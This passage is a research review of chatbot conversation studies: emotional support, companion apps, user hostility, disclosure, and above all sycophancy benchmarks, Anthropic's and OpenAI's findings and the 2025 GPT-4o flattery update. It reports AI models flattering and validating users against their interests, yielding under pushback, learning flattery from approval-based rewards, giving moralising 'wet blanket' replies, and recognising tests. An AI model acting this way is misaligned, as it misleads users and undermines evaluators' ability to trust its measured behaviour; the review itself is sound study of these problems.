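Mitiaeva and Xiao included emotional matching as one of the four parts of their accommodation score. It fell during conversations with ChatGPT, more strongly in ChatGPT's replies (*r* = −.167) than in users' messages (*r* = −.067). It hardly changed for one of the two speakers in Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations between people. Mitiaeva and Xiao conclude that ChatGPT drops the kind of matching that people keep up best.

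Message length could explain part of the fall in matching. The sentiment tool adds up the scores of individual words and scales the total to between −1 and 1. A long reply with forty mildly pleasant words therefore scores almost 1, while "make it shorter" scores 0. The two count as badly mismatched, even though the chatbot hasn't ignored the user's feelings. Such mismatches become more common as prompts get shorter. Message length doesn't obviously explain why matching fell faster in ChatGPT's replies, but even there it fell in 57% of conversations and rose in 43%.

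Users seem to change how they write when they want comfort. In their study of prompting habits, Zhu and colleagues sorted opening prompts into six kinds of task. For each user, they left out the task itself and compared the average wording of each kind of prompt with that of the user's other prompts. Requests for social and emotional support, which include companionship and personal advice, were nearly twice as far from the user's other prompts as random groups of prompts were. They were also over 25% further from them than coding requests were, the next most distinctive kind.

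Someone who uses bare commands to ask for essays and code may therefore write quite differently when lonely. But the task is hard to separate from the wording here, because the feeling in "I feel awful, please talk to me" could be part of either. The comparison is also between prompts from the same user, so it doesn't show whether people ask a chatbot for comfort in the words they would use with a friend.

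### How often people ask for support

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude.ai conversations as emotional use. This category covered personal exchanges that users began out of an emotional or psychological need, such as coaching, counselling and relationship advice, and excluded requests for stories. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Some of the counselling conversations came from professionals using Claude for clinical paperwork, not from people seeking help with their own problems.

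*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users asked what they should do in their personal lives in about 6% of conversations from March and April 2026, about twice the earlier figure. The two figures use different definitions, so they don't show that emotional use has doubled. "Should I pay off my credit card first?" counts as guidance but needn't involve any distress. Health made up 27% of the guidance conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Relationship guidance was about 0.7% of the whole sample. The newer study also filtered for unique users, which gives heavy users less weight.

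In the 2025 study, users' last three messages in a conversation were slightly more positive than their first three. This is weak evidence that Claude improved users' moods because, as Anthropic acknowledges, people tend to describe a problem first and discuss it in more neutral language later. People probably do the same when they tell a friend about a bad day.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) looked at who brings such problems to a chatbot. The researchers collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depression symptoms in the previous two weeks.

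| Average share of a person's conversations | Fewer symptoms (571 people) | At least moderate symptoms (195 people) |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Involving loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |

People with more symptoms brought up mental health nearly twice as often as people with fewer symptoms, though it was still a small part of their ChatGPT use. The group with fewer symptoms was almost three times as large, so it probably produced about 60% of all the mental health conversations. The questionnaire covers two weeks and the chat histories go back much further, so the study can't show whether the symptoms or the conversations came first.

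Emotional language is also a poor guide to who is depressed. Sehgal and colleagues trained a program to identify people with more symptoms from the words they wrote. It was right about 34% of the people it flagged, compared with 25% for flagging at random, and it missed just over half of those with more symptoms.

### Attachment and heavy use

The Anthropic studies can't measure attachment because they didn't follow users over time. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed ChatGPT users over time for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which combined an automated analysis of conversations, a survey with 4,076 responses and a controlled trial. Phang and colleagues report over 3 million conversations in the paper but over 4 million in one version of its abstract.

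A model answered up to 25 questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support, used affectionate language towards ChatGPT, or was distressed that it might be unavailable. These questions separate support-seeking, affection and signs of attachment better than a single "emotional" label would. One matching message flagged the whole conversation, so long conversations were more likely to be flagged.

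In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. The main analysis covered only voice, so it doesn't measure how often people type emotional messages.

Even among heavy users, emotional use was concentrated in a few people. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 users who had each been among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day. The majority of these users rarely or never showed most signs of emotional use, but the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The researchers calculated the top tenth separately for each sign, so the people who sought support most often weren't necessarily the most affectionate.

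The survey suggests that the model's labels reflect real differences between users. Among roughly 400 people with both survey answers and labelled conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend sought support and expressed affection more often. Only a minority of respondents saw it as a friend.

In a trial by Phang and colleagues, 981 people completed 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. On average, participants were less lonely at the end but also socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot establish whether either change would have happened without it.

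People who spent more time using ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. But they chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The assigned versions had mixed effects. After adjusting for time spent, people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, while people given personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. This adjustment is questionable because the version people were given may have affected how long they used it.

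The engaging voice showed more signs of emotion than the neutral one, but its users didn't consistently show more in return. Similarly, in the embassy experiment by Derner and colleagues, a friendly chatbot didn't clearly make its users friendlier.

### Companion apps

Replika and Character.AI offer users a companion or character to talk to, so much of their purpose is emotional conversation. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) uses over 30,000 screenshots of such chats that users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A model transcribed the screenshots with about 90% accuracy, and a classifier scored each turn for eight emotions.

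Users expressed more anger and disgust than the chatbots did, and less joy, optimism and sadness. The two did not differ significantly in love, fear or surprise.

The emotions chatbots expressed also followed those of their users. When a user's joy score rose by 0.30, the chatbot's next score rose by about 0.10 on average, while for anger the rise was only about 0.03. Chu and colleagues describe the chatbots as amplifying users' emotions because the chatbots' scores rose above their own average after an emotional message. This shows that the chatbots responded to users' emotions, but not that they expressed them more strongly than users did, and the small increases suggest that they expressed them less strongly.

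Chu and colleagues also argue that this mirroring closely resembles how people form bonds. But they compared real user-chatbot conversations with random pairings of users and chatbots, not with conversations between people, so friends might match each other's emotions much more or less closely. Many of the emotions were part of a role, as when a chatbot wrote that it smiled or blushed.

The screenshots don't reliably show how often such emotions occur, because their median length is five turns and people tend to post the funny, shocking or touching parts. Comparing the two speakers within a screenshot reduces this problem, but users may still have picked moments when the chatbot was unusually sweet.

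In the conversations with the most self-disclosure (telling the chatbot private facts or feelings), *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found emotional distress in 60.8%, suicidal thoughts in 18.0% and substance use in 17.5%. People who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, and in one of the analyses this link was stronger among those who disclosed more. The paper notes that people who already feel worse may be more likely to look for a companion.

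### Anger at the chatbot

About a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to an analysis by the company Searchable. The figure comes from messages people sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026, although a Taiwanese news report, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), calls it a survey. *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, puts the number of messages at 8 million. It also reports that a third of users insult chatbots "regularly", which is a much stronger claim than that they did so at some point in a year.

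Abusive messages to chatbots are rare. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 1.5 million user messages in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They flagged 3.0% as possible mistreatment of the chatbot, using a word list and an automatic moderation tool, and estimated the true rate at 0.90% after correcting for false alarms. About half of the genuine cases found by the word list were attempts to pressure the model into breaking its rules or producing sexual content, rather than insults or threats.

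The correction matters because most angry-looking words aren't aimed at the chatbot. Users were swearing at it in only nine of the 78 messages that the word list flagged for profanity. Among messages that the moderation tool flagged for harassment or hate but the word list didn't, only 8.1% targeted the chatbot, and most of the others asked it to write something toxic. The detectors also missed some cases, so 0.90% is a rough estimate.

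A third of users can have insulted a chatbot even if less than 1% of messages contain an insult. Suppose 0.45% of messages contain one and every user is equally likely to send one. The chance that a user has sent at least one insult after *n* messages is then 1 − 0.9955ⁿ, which reaches a third after about 90 messages. Many people send that many in a year. Some users insult chatbots far more than others, so the average user would have to send more messages before a third of users had sent an insult. The rate in Searchable's data may also differ from the rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a site where people went to test models in 2023.

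Neither study includes conversations between people for comparison. A customer might swear at a company's staff just as often after three wrong answers, so these figures don't show that people are angrier with chatbots than with human staff.

Much of users' anger follows a failure by the chatbot. In Searchable's analysis, 52% of hostile messages came after the chatbot ignored instructions, gave a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after it refused a request or lectured the user. Zeng and colleagues found that insults and threats built up over a conversation, while attempts to override the model's rules were concentrated in the opening message.

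Users were also more likely to be hostile after the chatbot had apologised, but models that apologised more often received less hostility overall (*r* = −.47). People may be angry about the mistake rather than the apology.

Counting insults misses a lot of ordinary irritation. Students quoted in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) expressed frustration without insults, telling ChatGPT "thats still wrong" and "ur wrong". Such messages were among the strongest signs that a student would stop engaging with ChatGPT.

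Swearing probably doesn't get users a better answer, but the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. 葉 reports that problems were resolved in 24% of cases with insults and 35% of cases without. People are more likely to swear when a problem is already proving hard, which could produce that gap even if the insults had no effect. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has banned sustained and needless abuse of Claude, which does not seem to cover a single outburst.

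### Whether people open up more to machines

In DuckDuckGo's survey *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of users, and 56% of AI enthusiasts, said they told chatbots things they kept from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and benefits from concern about this, but the result is plausible because a chatbot won't repeat a secret to the user's friends. The survey doesn't show that people disclose more to chatbots overall, since someone might tell ChatGPT one secret and tell a close friend a dozen things they would never type.

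Experiments support the narrower claim that people disclose more to some machines than to others. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) summarises studies in which people revealed more to robots that seemed empathetic and unlikely to judge them, and more to an empathetic language model than to a factual one. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which people disclosed more about sensitive topics when the chatbot also disclosed things about itself.

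None of these results compares talking to a machine with talking to a person. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists* also summarises an experiment that did, which found no significant difference in the topics people chose to discuss with a human, a humanoid robot and a voice-only agent. But topic is a crude measure of openness, because two people can both talk about their families while one mentions a weekend visit and the other a violent father.

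If people hold back because they fear judgement, chatbots should have the biggest advantage on embarrassing subjects and lose it when another person might read the conversation. Some people who shared a chatbot account opened separate accounts for private questions, which fits the second prediction.

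## Agreement, flattery and requests for a verdict

People who tell a chatbot about a quarrel or a hard decision often want its opinion, and the way they ask can make it obvious which answer they want. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Anthropic describes it as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. Under both definitions, agreement is sycophantic only if the user loses something by it.

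Suppose a tenant pastes in a lease that gives the landlord 30 days to return a deposit, and writes "He has to pay me back within a week, right?" A chatbot that replies "Yes, and good for you for standing up to him" is being sycophantic, because the lease contradicts it. Four variations on this exchange look similar but aren't sycophantic:

- **Courtesy.** The chatbot says it was sensible to check, then points out that the landlord has 30 days.
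- **Copied style.** The tenant writes in lower case with no punctuation, and the chatbot answers "nope, he gets 30 days". ChatGPT copies its users' language a good deal, but copying someone's style doesn't mean agreeing with them.
- **Following instructions.** The tenant knows about the 30 days and wants an email asking for the money within a week anyway. The chatbot writes it.
- **A good reason.** The chatbot says 30 days, the tenant pastes in a signed amendment that says seven, and the chatbot changes its answer. If the tenant had only replied "I'm sure it's a week" and the chatbot had given in, that would be sycophancy.

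A log shows whether a chatbot agreed, praised the user or changed its answer after an objection, but seldom whether it was right to do so. Most people who argue with a chatbot don't paste in the evidence, so "You're right, I apologise" could follow a valid correction or a mistaken one.

In tests, researchers can ask questions with known answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which models gave up correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" Models also agreed more often with users who stated their view in the question than with users who objected to the answer afterwards.

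There is no known right answer to a quarrel, and a chat log contains only one person's account of it. The log also doesn't record what the user did afterwards, such as apologising or resigning. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked if they hadn't asked Claude. In its study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned looking for support elsewhere, but others may have done so without mentioning it.

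### Questions that ask for a verdict

Flattery matters more when people ask the chatbot to decide something for them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) call a model an "oracle" if the user asks it to settle a personal question rather than help them think it through. They distinguish four tasks, each with an oracle role and an alternative.

| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
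|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Interpreter: "Is she angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "What might she have meant?" |
| Judging conduct | Evaluator: "Was I wrong to leave early?" | Deliberator: "How might the others see it?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: "Tell him I can't come" | Editor: "Make my message warmer" |

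The oracle category is broad. Someone who asks for a text cancelling dinner has handed over the wording, but hardly their judgement.

Cheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label 60,376 English prompts from WildChat and 8,526 from ThoughtTrace, after a filter had removed WildChat prompts with no personal element. The model's labels matched those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other (kappa of about 0.67). Even after the filter, only 18% of the WildChat prompts fitted one of the eight roles, compared with 38% of those from ThoughtTrace. Users asked for a verdict in more than 90% of prompts when they wanted to understand someone or judge conduct, compared with about 45% when they were choosing what to do.

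According to the abstract, oracle use in these prompts increased between 2023 and 2026. But ThoughtTrace was collected only once, in 2026, so the trend comes from WildChat alone, and the WildChat data ends before 2026. Cheng and colleagues date that data from February 2023 to May 2024, although its size matches the later release, which runs to July 2025.

Among personal questions in WildChat, requests to interpret and requests to evaluate both became more common (*r* = 0.55 for each), while requests for options became less common (*r* = −0.72). As a share of all the prompts examined, only requests to interpret rose significantly. The rise in requests to evaluate (*p* = 0.04) could easily be chance, because there were eight roles to test.

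The evidence that runs up to 2026 comes from 52 Americans who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, a total of 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Their oracle use rose steadily (*r* = 0.80 across three-month periods), especially requests to interpret (*r* = 0.92). These correlations measure how consistent the rise was, not how large. The study admitted only people who regularly used a chatbot for personal matters. This excluded anyone who had tried it and given up, which probably made a rise more likely.

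Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they most often gave the chatbot. As a group, they thought they used it as a decision-maker less than in three other roles, but that was its most common role. They ranked asking for considerations on both sides second, but it was the second least common. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said about the right amount.

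People also ask each other for verdicts, so Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a real decision with a partner. They told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. Every partner was in fact GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which posed as a person when necessary. Participants who were told their partner was an AI asked for a verdict in 20.0% of messages, compared with 11.1% for those told it was a person. In the first group, 65% asked for a verdict at least once, compared with 51% in the second.

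This is some of the most direct evidence that people ask a chatbot questions differently than they ask a person. But a model playing a person also writes differently from one that isn't, so its replies may have caused part of the difference. Comparing only the opening messages, which people wrote before seeing any reply, would isolate the effect of what they believed they were talking to.

Flattery doesn't seem to be the main reason people ask for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people used a chatbot that affirmed them, challenged them or took a balanced approach. The affirming and challenging chatbots both encouraged slightly more requests for a verdict. Oracle messages made up 5.4% and 5.5% of their messages respectively, compared with 4.4% for the balanced chatbot.

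### Model and human answers to the same dilemmas

Researchers have tested whether chatbots flatter more than people do by giving models questions that people had already answered. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a test called ELEPHANT on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 3,027 requests for personal advice. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face, the term for self-image in Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness.

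| What the answer does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges, or suggests instead of telling | 87% | 20% |
| Recommends only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the premise of the question | 90% | 60% |

Comfort and hedging may only be polite, since a gentle answer can still tell someone they are wrong. Accepting a bad premise is closer to sycophancy. For example, one longboarder asked how to become more fearless after some bad falls and nearly being hit by a car. A human replied that fear was a good ally, while GPT-4o offered ways to rebuild confidence. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, describes a later version of ELEPHANT with four dimensions: validation, indirectness, framing and moral judgement.

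To test moral judgement, Cheng and colleagues used posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. When readers had blamed the poster, the models cleared them 42% of the time. This is the paper's best-known result, but it counts only mistakes in the user's favour. The researchers also tested an equal number of posts where readers had cleared the poster, and the models blamed many of those posters.

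An impartial judge who made random mistakes would make equal shares of both kinds. Because half the posters were at fault, a model's lean towards the user can be calculated as

lean = (share wrongly cleared − share wrongly blamed) / 2

The result is how many percentage points more often the model cleared people than readers did. These are the results when the models could give only a verdict:

| Model | Wrongly cleared | Wrongly blamed | Lean, in points |
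|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% | +23.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% | +15 |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 44% | −3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% | −14.5 |
| Average of all eight | 44% | 25% | +9.5 |

GPT-4o clearly favoured the user. Gemini, which the paper ranks as the least sycophantic model, was simply harsh. On average, the models favoured the user by nearly ten points, much less than a reader might infer from the 42% figure. When GPT-4o could write a full answer, its bias towards the user dropped to 7.5 points, partly because any mention of wrongdoing was cautiously counted as blame.

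Asking for criticism can make a model harsher without making it more accurate. When Cheng and colleagues added a request for direct advice, "even if critical", Llama 4 Scout wrongly cleared 8% of the guilty, down from 34%, but wrongly blamed 77% of the innocent, up from 38%. Its overall accuracy fell from 64% to 57%.

Sycophancy tests can also rank the same models differently. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which mainly tests agreement on facts, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. The paper treats siding with both parties to a conflict as the clearest sign of sycophancy, because it requires inconsistent moral judgements. Testing for this also doesn't depend on whether Reddit's readers were right.

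The most widely reported comparison, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On the 3,027 advice questions, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and models "48% more". This almost certainly means 48 percentage points more, which gives a rate of 87% rather than 58%, because a chart in the paper shows each model's difference from 39%.

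That percentage leaves out answers that neither affirmed nor rejected what the user did. The median model explicitly took a side in 885 of its 3,027 answers. If it affirmed the user in 87% of those, it did so in about a quarter of all its answers.

On Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be at fault, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time, compared with 0% for people. The human figure is zero because the study included only posts with that verdict. Individual readers would sometimes have disagreed with it, so a fairer human baseline would be how often one randomly chosen person sides with the poster.

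### Whether Reddit is too harsh

The human answers to the advice questions came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, according to an earlier preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Redditors and columnists write for an audience, which may reward bluntness or wit, and they don't have to see the person again. A friend would probably offer comfort more often than the 22% in the ELEPHANT results, and might hedge more too.

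But it isn't clear that Reddit's verdicts are too severe. *Social Sycophancy* cites research showing that the forum clears a disproportionate share of posters, but it also cites critics who think its users are too harsh. The 2026 paper reports that its findings held when online crowdworkers judged the posts instead. Harshness on Reddit therefore can't easily explain the whole gap in verdicts, though crowdworkers are also strangers to the posters.

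ELEPHANT also treats some cautious advice as sycophancy. One person wrote about a partner who had started vaping and seemed to be lying. The human reply advised ending the relationship. GPT-4o suggested talking openly and seeking professional help, which ELEPHANT counted as sycophantic because it wouldn't change the situation. GPT-4o's advice may be more responsible, though, when the adviser has read only one side of the story.

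Friends aren't reliably frank either. Jain and colleagues point out that people also flatter each other to win approval, persuade or build a connection. But a friend may know both parties and have to live with the consequences of bad advice, and *Social Sycophancy* suggests that this makes people less likely to validate everything. No comparison has yet established whether chatbots are more flattering than the friends people would otherwise ask.

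Flattery from a person may be as persuasive as flattery from a chatbot. In one of the 2026 paper's experiments, 801 people imagined being at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. The supportive reply made them feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, and whether they thought a person or an AI had written it made no significant difference. They trusted the reply more, though, if they thought it came from a person.

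In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than those who used a critical version. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them surer of themselves.

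### How a user's history changes the answer

Most of these tests give the model a single question with no earlier conversation. Jain and colleagues instead had 38 American college students use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice with and without this chat history. They counted a model as more sycophantic if its advice less often implied that the user had done something wrong.

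The biggest increases came from memory profiles, which summarise what a model has learned about a user. A profile raised sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, full conversations raised sycophancy by 25%, but a profile made no significant difference. Neither profiles nor full conversations affected GPT-5.1 significantly.

Some of the rise in sycophancy doesn't depend on knowing the user. Invented conversations, rather than the participants' own, raised sycophancy by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long exchange of helpful answers may be enough to make these models more agreeable.

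Jain and colleagues also tested whether models slant political explanations towards a user's views. This happened only when the model could infer those views. GPT-4.1 Mini did so at least fairly well for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. In those cases, participants rated the explanations as closer to their own perspective by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Such explanations might contain no false statements or praise, so the slant would be hard to notice in a log.

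WildChat probably understates these effects, since its conversations are short and each started afresh. Tests may also miss them, because researchers usually reach models through a programming interface, while most people use an app. The paper on access modes finds that social sycophancy differs between the two, and notes that companies often tune their apps for warmth and rapport.

### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

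Anthropic measured sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which Claude.ai users asked for personal guidance in March and April 2026. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all the conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

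Nine per cent is far below the rates from Reddit, but the Reddit tests included only people whom readers had blamed, while many of Claude's users probably had sensible plans and deserved agreement. If one in five users was making a serious mistake, sycophancy in 9% of all conversations could mean that Claude was sycophantic towards nearly half of those users. The model that judged the conversations was also a version of Claude and saw only the user's side of the story, although staff checked a small number of its labels.

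Sycophancy was twice as common when the user pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%). Anthropic concludes that Claude is more likely to give in under pressure, which is plausible. But the definition of sycophancy includes abandoning a position when challenged, so Claude has one more way to fail when users push back. Some users may also have had good reasons for pushing back that the judge didn't recognise.

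Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations in which users pushed back in similar ways. It tested them by having them continue real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what came before. But it may also exaggerate the improvement, since some of the original failures were presumably chance and even the same model might not repeat them. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

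### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company accidentally making a chatbot more sycophantic. The new version, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

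OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the probable cause. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to produce more answers like those with high scores. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

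For example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and the model learns to flatter users even though their preferences haven't changed.

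User approval was only part of the cause. OpenAI thinks the update's changes to how the model used memory and more recent data may each have contributed too. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI put more of the blame on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on users' approval. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

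Other evidence suggests that people reward flattery. In the 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. *Social Sycophancy* examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets that record which answers were preferred. An AI model chose the preferred answers for 99 of the requests, and people chose the rest. The preferred answers contained more comfort and hedging but were no more likely to accept a bad premise. People may therefore reward a gentle manner more than bad advice, but training on their choices could still encourage both if they tend to occur together.

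### Newer models

Figures for newer models suggest less sycophancy, but they are hard to compare. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists preliminary results for GPT-5 that show sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. It gives no starting rate, so the 69% fall could be from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. Sonnet 5 was also better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic found that this ability had only a modest effect on the model's behaviour, but it makes measurements from real conversations more important.

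An experiment from October 2026 suggests that ordinary chatbots still have much the same effect on people as flattering ones. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes how Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behaviour. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again, but those with the challenging one wrote longer messages and felt they had learned more. The default model's results were close to the validating one's. This doesn't prove that it was equally sycophantic, since people could enjoy a chatbot and write little to it for other reasons.

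### How much agreement people want

Some validation is useful. A person who has just lost a parent and asks whether they visited often enough probably needs comfort more than a count of their visits. *Social Sycophancy* acknowledges that people may turn to a chatbot for emotional validation, and that too much correction can also do harm. Confident, direct advice is also worse than hedged advice if it turns out to be wrong.

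People's stated preferences also depend on how researchers ask. *LLMs as Oracles* had 200 crowdworkers compare answers that gave a verdict with answers from models trained to leave the judgement to the user. The workers preferred the verdicts overall, but chose the other answers when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. Of the 52 people who donated their histories, six leaned towards wanting an AI to tell them what to do, 22 leaned towards wanting help to reach their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance.

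## Sexual, toxic and private content

Moderators may worry about a message to a chatbot because it is offensive (it insults, threatens or demeans someone), because it is sexual, or because it reveals private facts about the user or somebody else. Companies often restrict sexual messages even though most are lawful. Researchers who study chat logs usually call both offensive and sexual messages "toxic", and use separate tools to look for private facts.

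It is often hard to tell from the words alone whether a message is sexual, toxic or private. A novelist's request for a scene in which a soldier threatens a prisoner contains a threat, but the novelist isn't threatening anyone. A question about a rash that appeared after sex with a new partner is medical and very private, but neither erotic nor offensive. An erotic story about two vampires exposes nobody except perhaps the user, while the same story about two named colleagues could humiliate them.

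Researchers' and companies' labels also blur these distinctions. OpenAI's labelling guide in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) separates erotic content from "generally illegal" sexual content, but the second label covers any depiction of acts such as incest or rape, so a lawful novel could receive it. The word list that Zeng and colleagues used to find mistreatment of chatbots counts "write an erotic story" as sexual coercion, although a request isn't coercion. Fiction also complicates privacy research. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) had to instruct its model to extract only facts about the users themselves from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, because so many of the sexual details belonged to fictional characters.

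### How much the moderation tools flag

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's Moderation service and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, on the first release of WildChat. They also ran OpenAI's tool on a random 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Log and tool | User turns flagged | Chatbot turns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| WildChat, OpenAI Moderation | 6.05% | 5.18% |
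| WildChat, both tools | 3.73% | 2.50% |
| WildChat, at least one tool | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI Moderation | 3.08% | 4.12% |

The tools agreed on only 36% of the user turns that at least one of them flagged (a kappa of about 0.49). Zhao and colleagues read some of the turns that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool seems to miss many toxic turns that the other catches. But they set Detoxify to flag anything scoring above 0.1, and a higher cutoff would have lowered the 10.46% figure.

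Most of this "toxicity" is sexual content. OpenAI's tool classed 88.5% of the user turns it flagged in WildChat as sexual, but flagged only 0.70% of turns for harassment and 0.14% for hate. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues counted 54,427 conversations (5.4%) with at least one flagged message. Of these, 62% contained sexual content and 39% harassment, with some overlap. The 5.4% isn't comparable with the rates in the table, because one flagged message was enough to count a whole conversation.

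Zheng and colleagues expect the true figure to be higher, since they found many harmful messages that OpenAI's tool had missed. They built a small test mostly from such messages. A newer version of the tool had an F1 score of 0.36 on this test, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. The result shows that the tool struggled with difficult messages, but the test doesn't measure how many of them the log contains.

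Users' messages were flagged more often than chatbots' replies in WildChat but less often in LMSYS-Chat-1M, probably because the two sites ran different models. For every 100 LMSYS conversations in which the tool flagged a user's message, it flagged a reply in about 85 with Vicuna-13B, 30 with GPT-4 and 6 with Llama-2-13B-chat. In April and May 2023, WildChat's replies were also flagged more often than its users' messages. The rate for replies then dropped sharply, and Zhao and colleagues think this was mainly because OpenAI updated its models in late June.

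People who wanted sexual content may also have chosen models that would produce it. The tool flagged a user's message in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, which produced a lot of sexual content, compared with 3% for the default Vicuna-13B. But Zheng and colleagues didn't remove duplicates from these counts, so a few persistent users or a script could account for much of the gap.

### Whether users or models start it

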